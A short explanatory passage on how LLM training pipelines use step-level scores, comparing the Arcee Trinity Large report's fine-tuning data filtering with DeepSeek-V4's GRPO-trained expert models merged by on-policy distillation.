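Broad descriptions of training often leave the role of step scores unclear. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering fine-tuning data for "quality, formatting, and length". Much of the coding data consists of full agent trajectories, with edits, tool calls and test results. A quality filter could score each step of these trajectories, but it could equally score each trajectory as a whole. Arcee also calls this stage of training relatively light and the model a preliminary release, so its choices are weak evidence about what works best.

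*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different pipeline, in which DeepSeek trains separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. Each is fine-tuned and then trained using GRPO with reward models "tailored to specific success criteria". Those criteria could be a correct answer, a passed test or sound reasoning, so it is unclear from this phrase whether any of the reward models scores individual steps.

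DeepSeek then merges the experts into a single model through on-policy distillation, with the experts as teachers. The student model gets feedback on every token, which could reduce the need for step scores at that stage, although a filter like the one in *Beyond Imitation* might still be useful.
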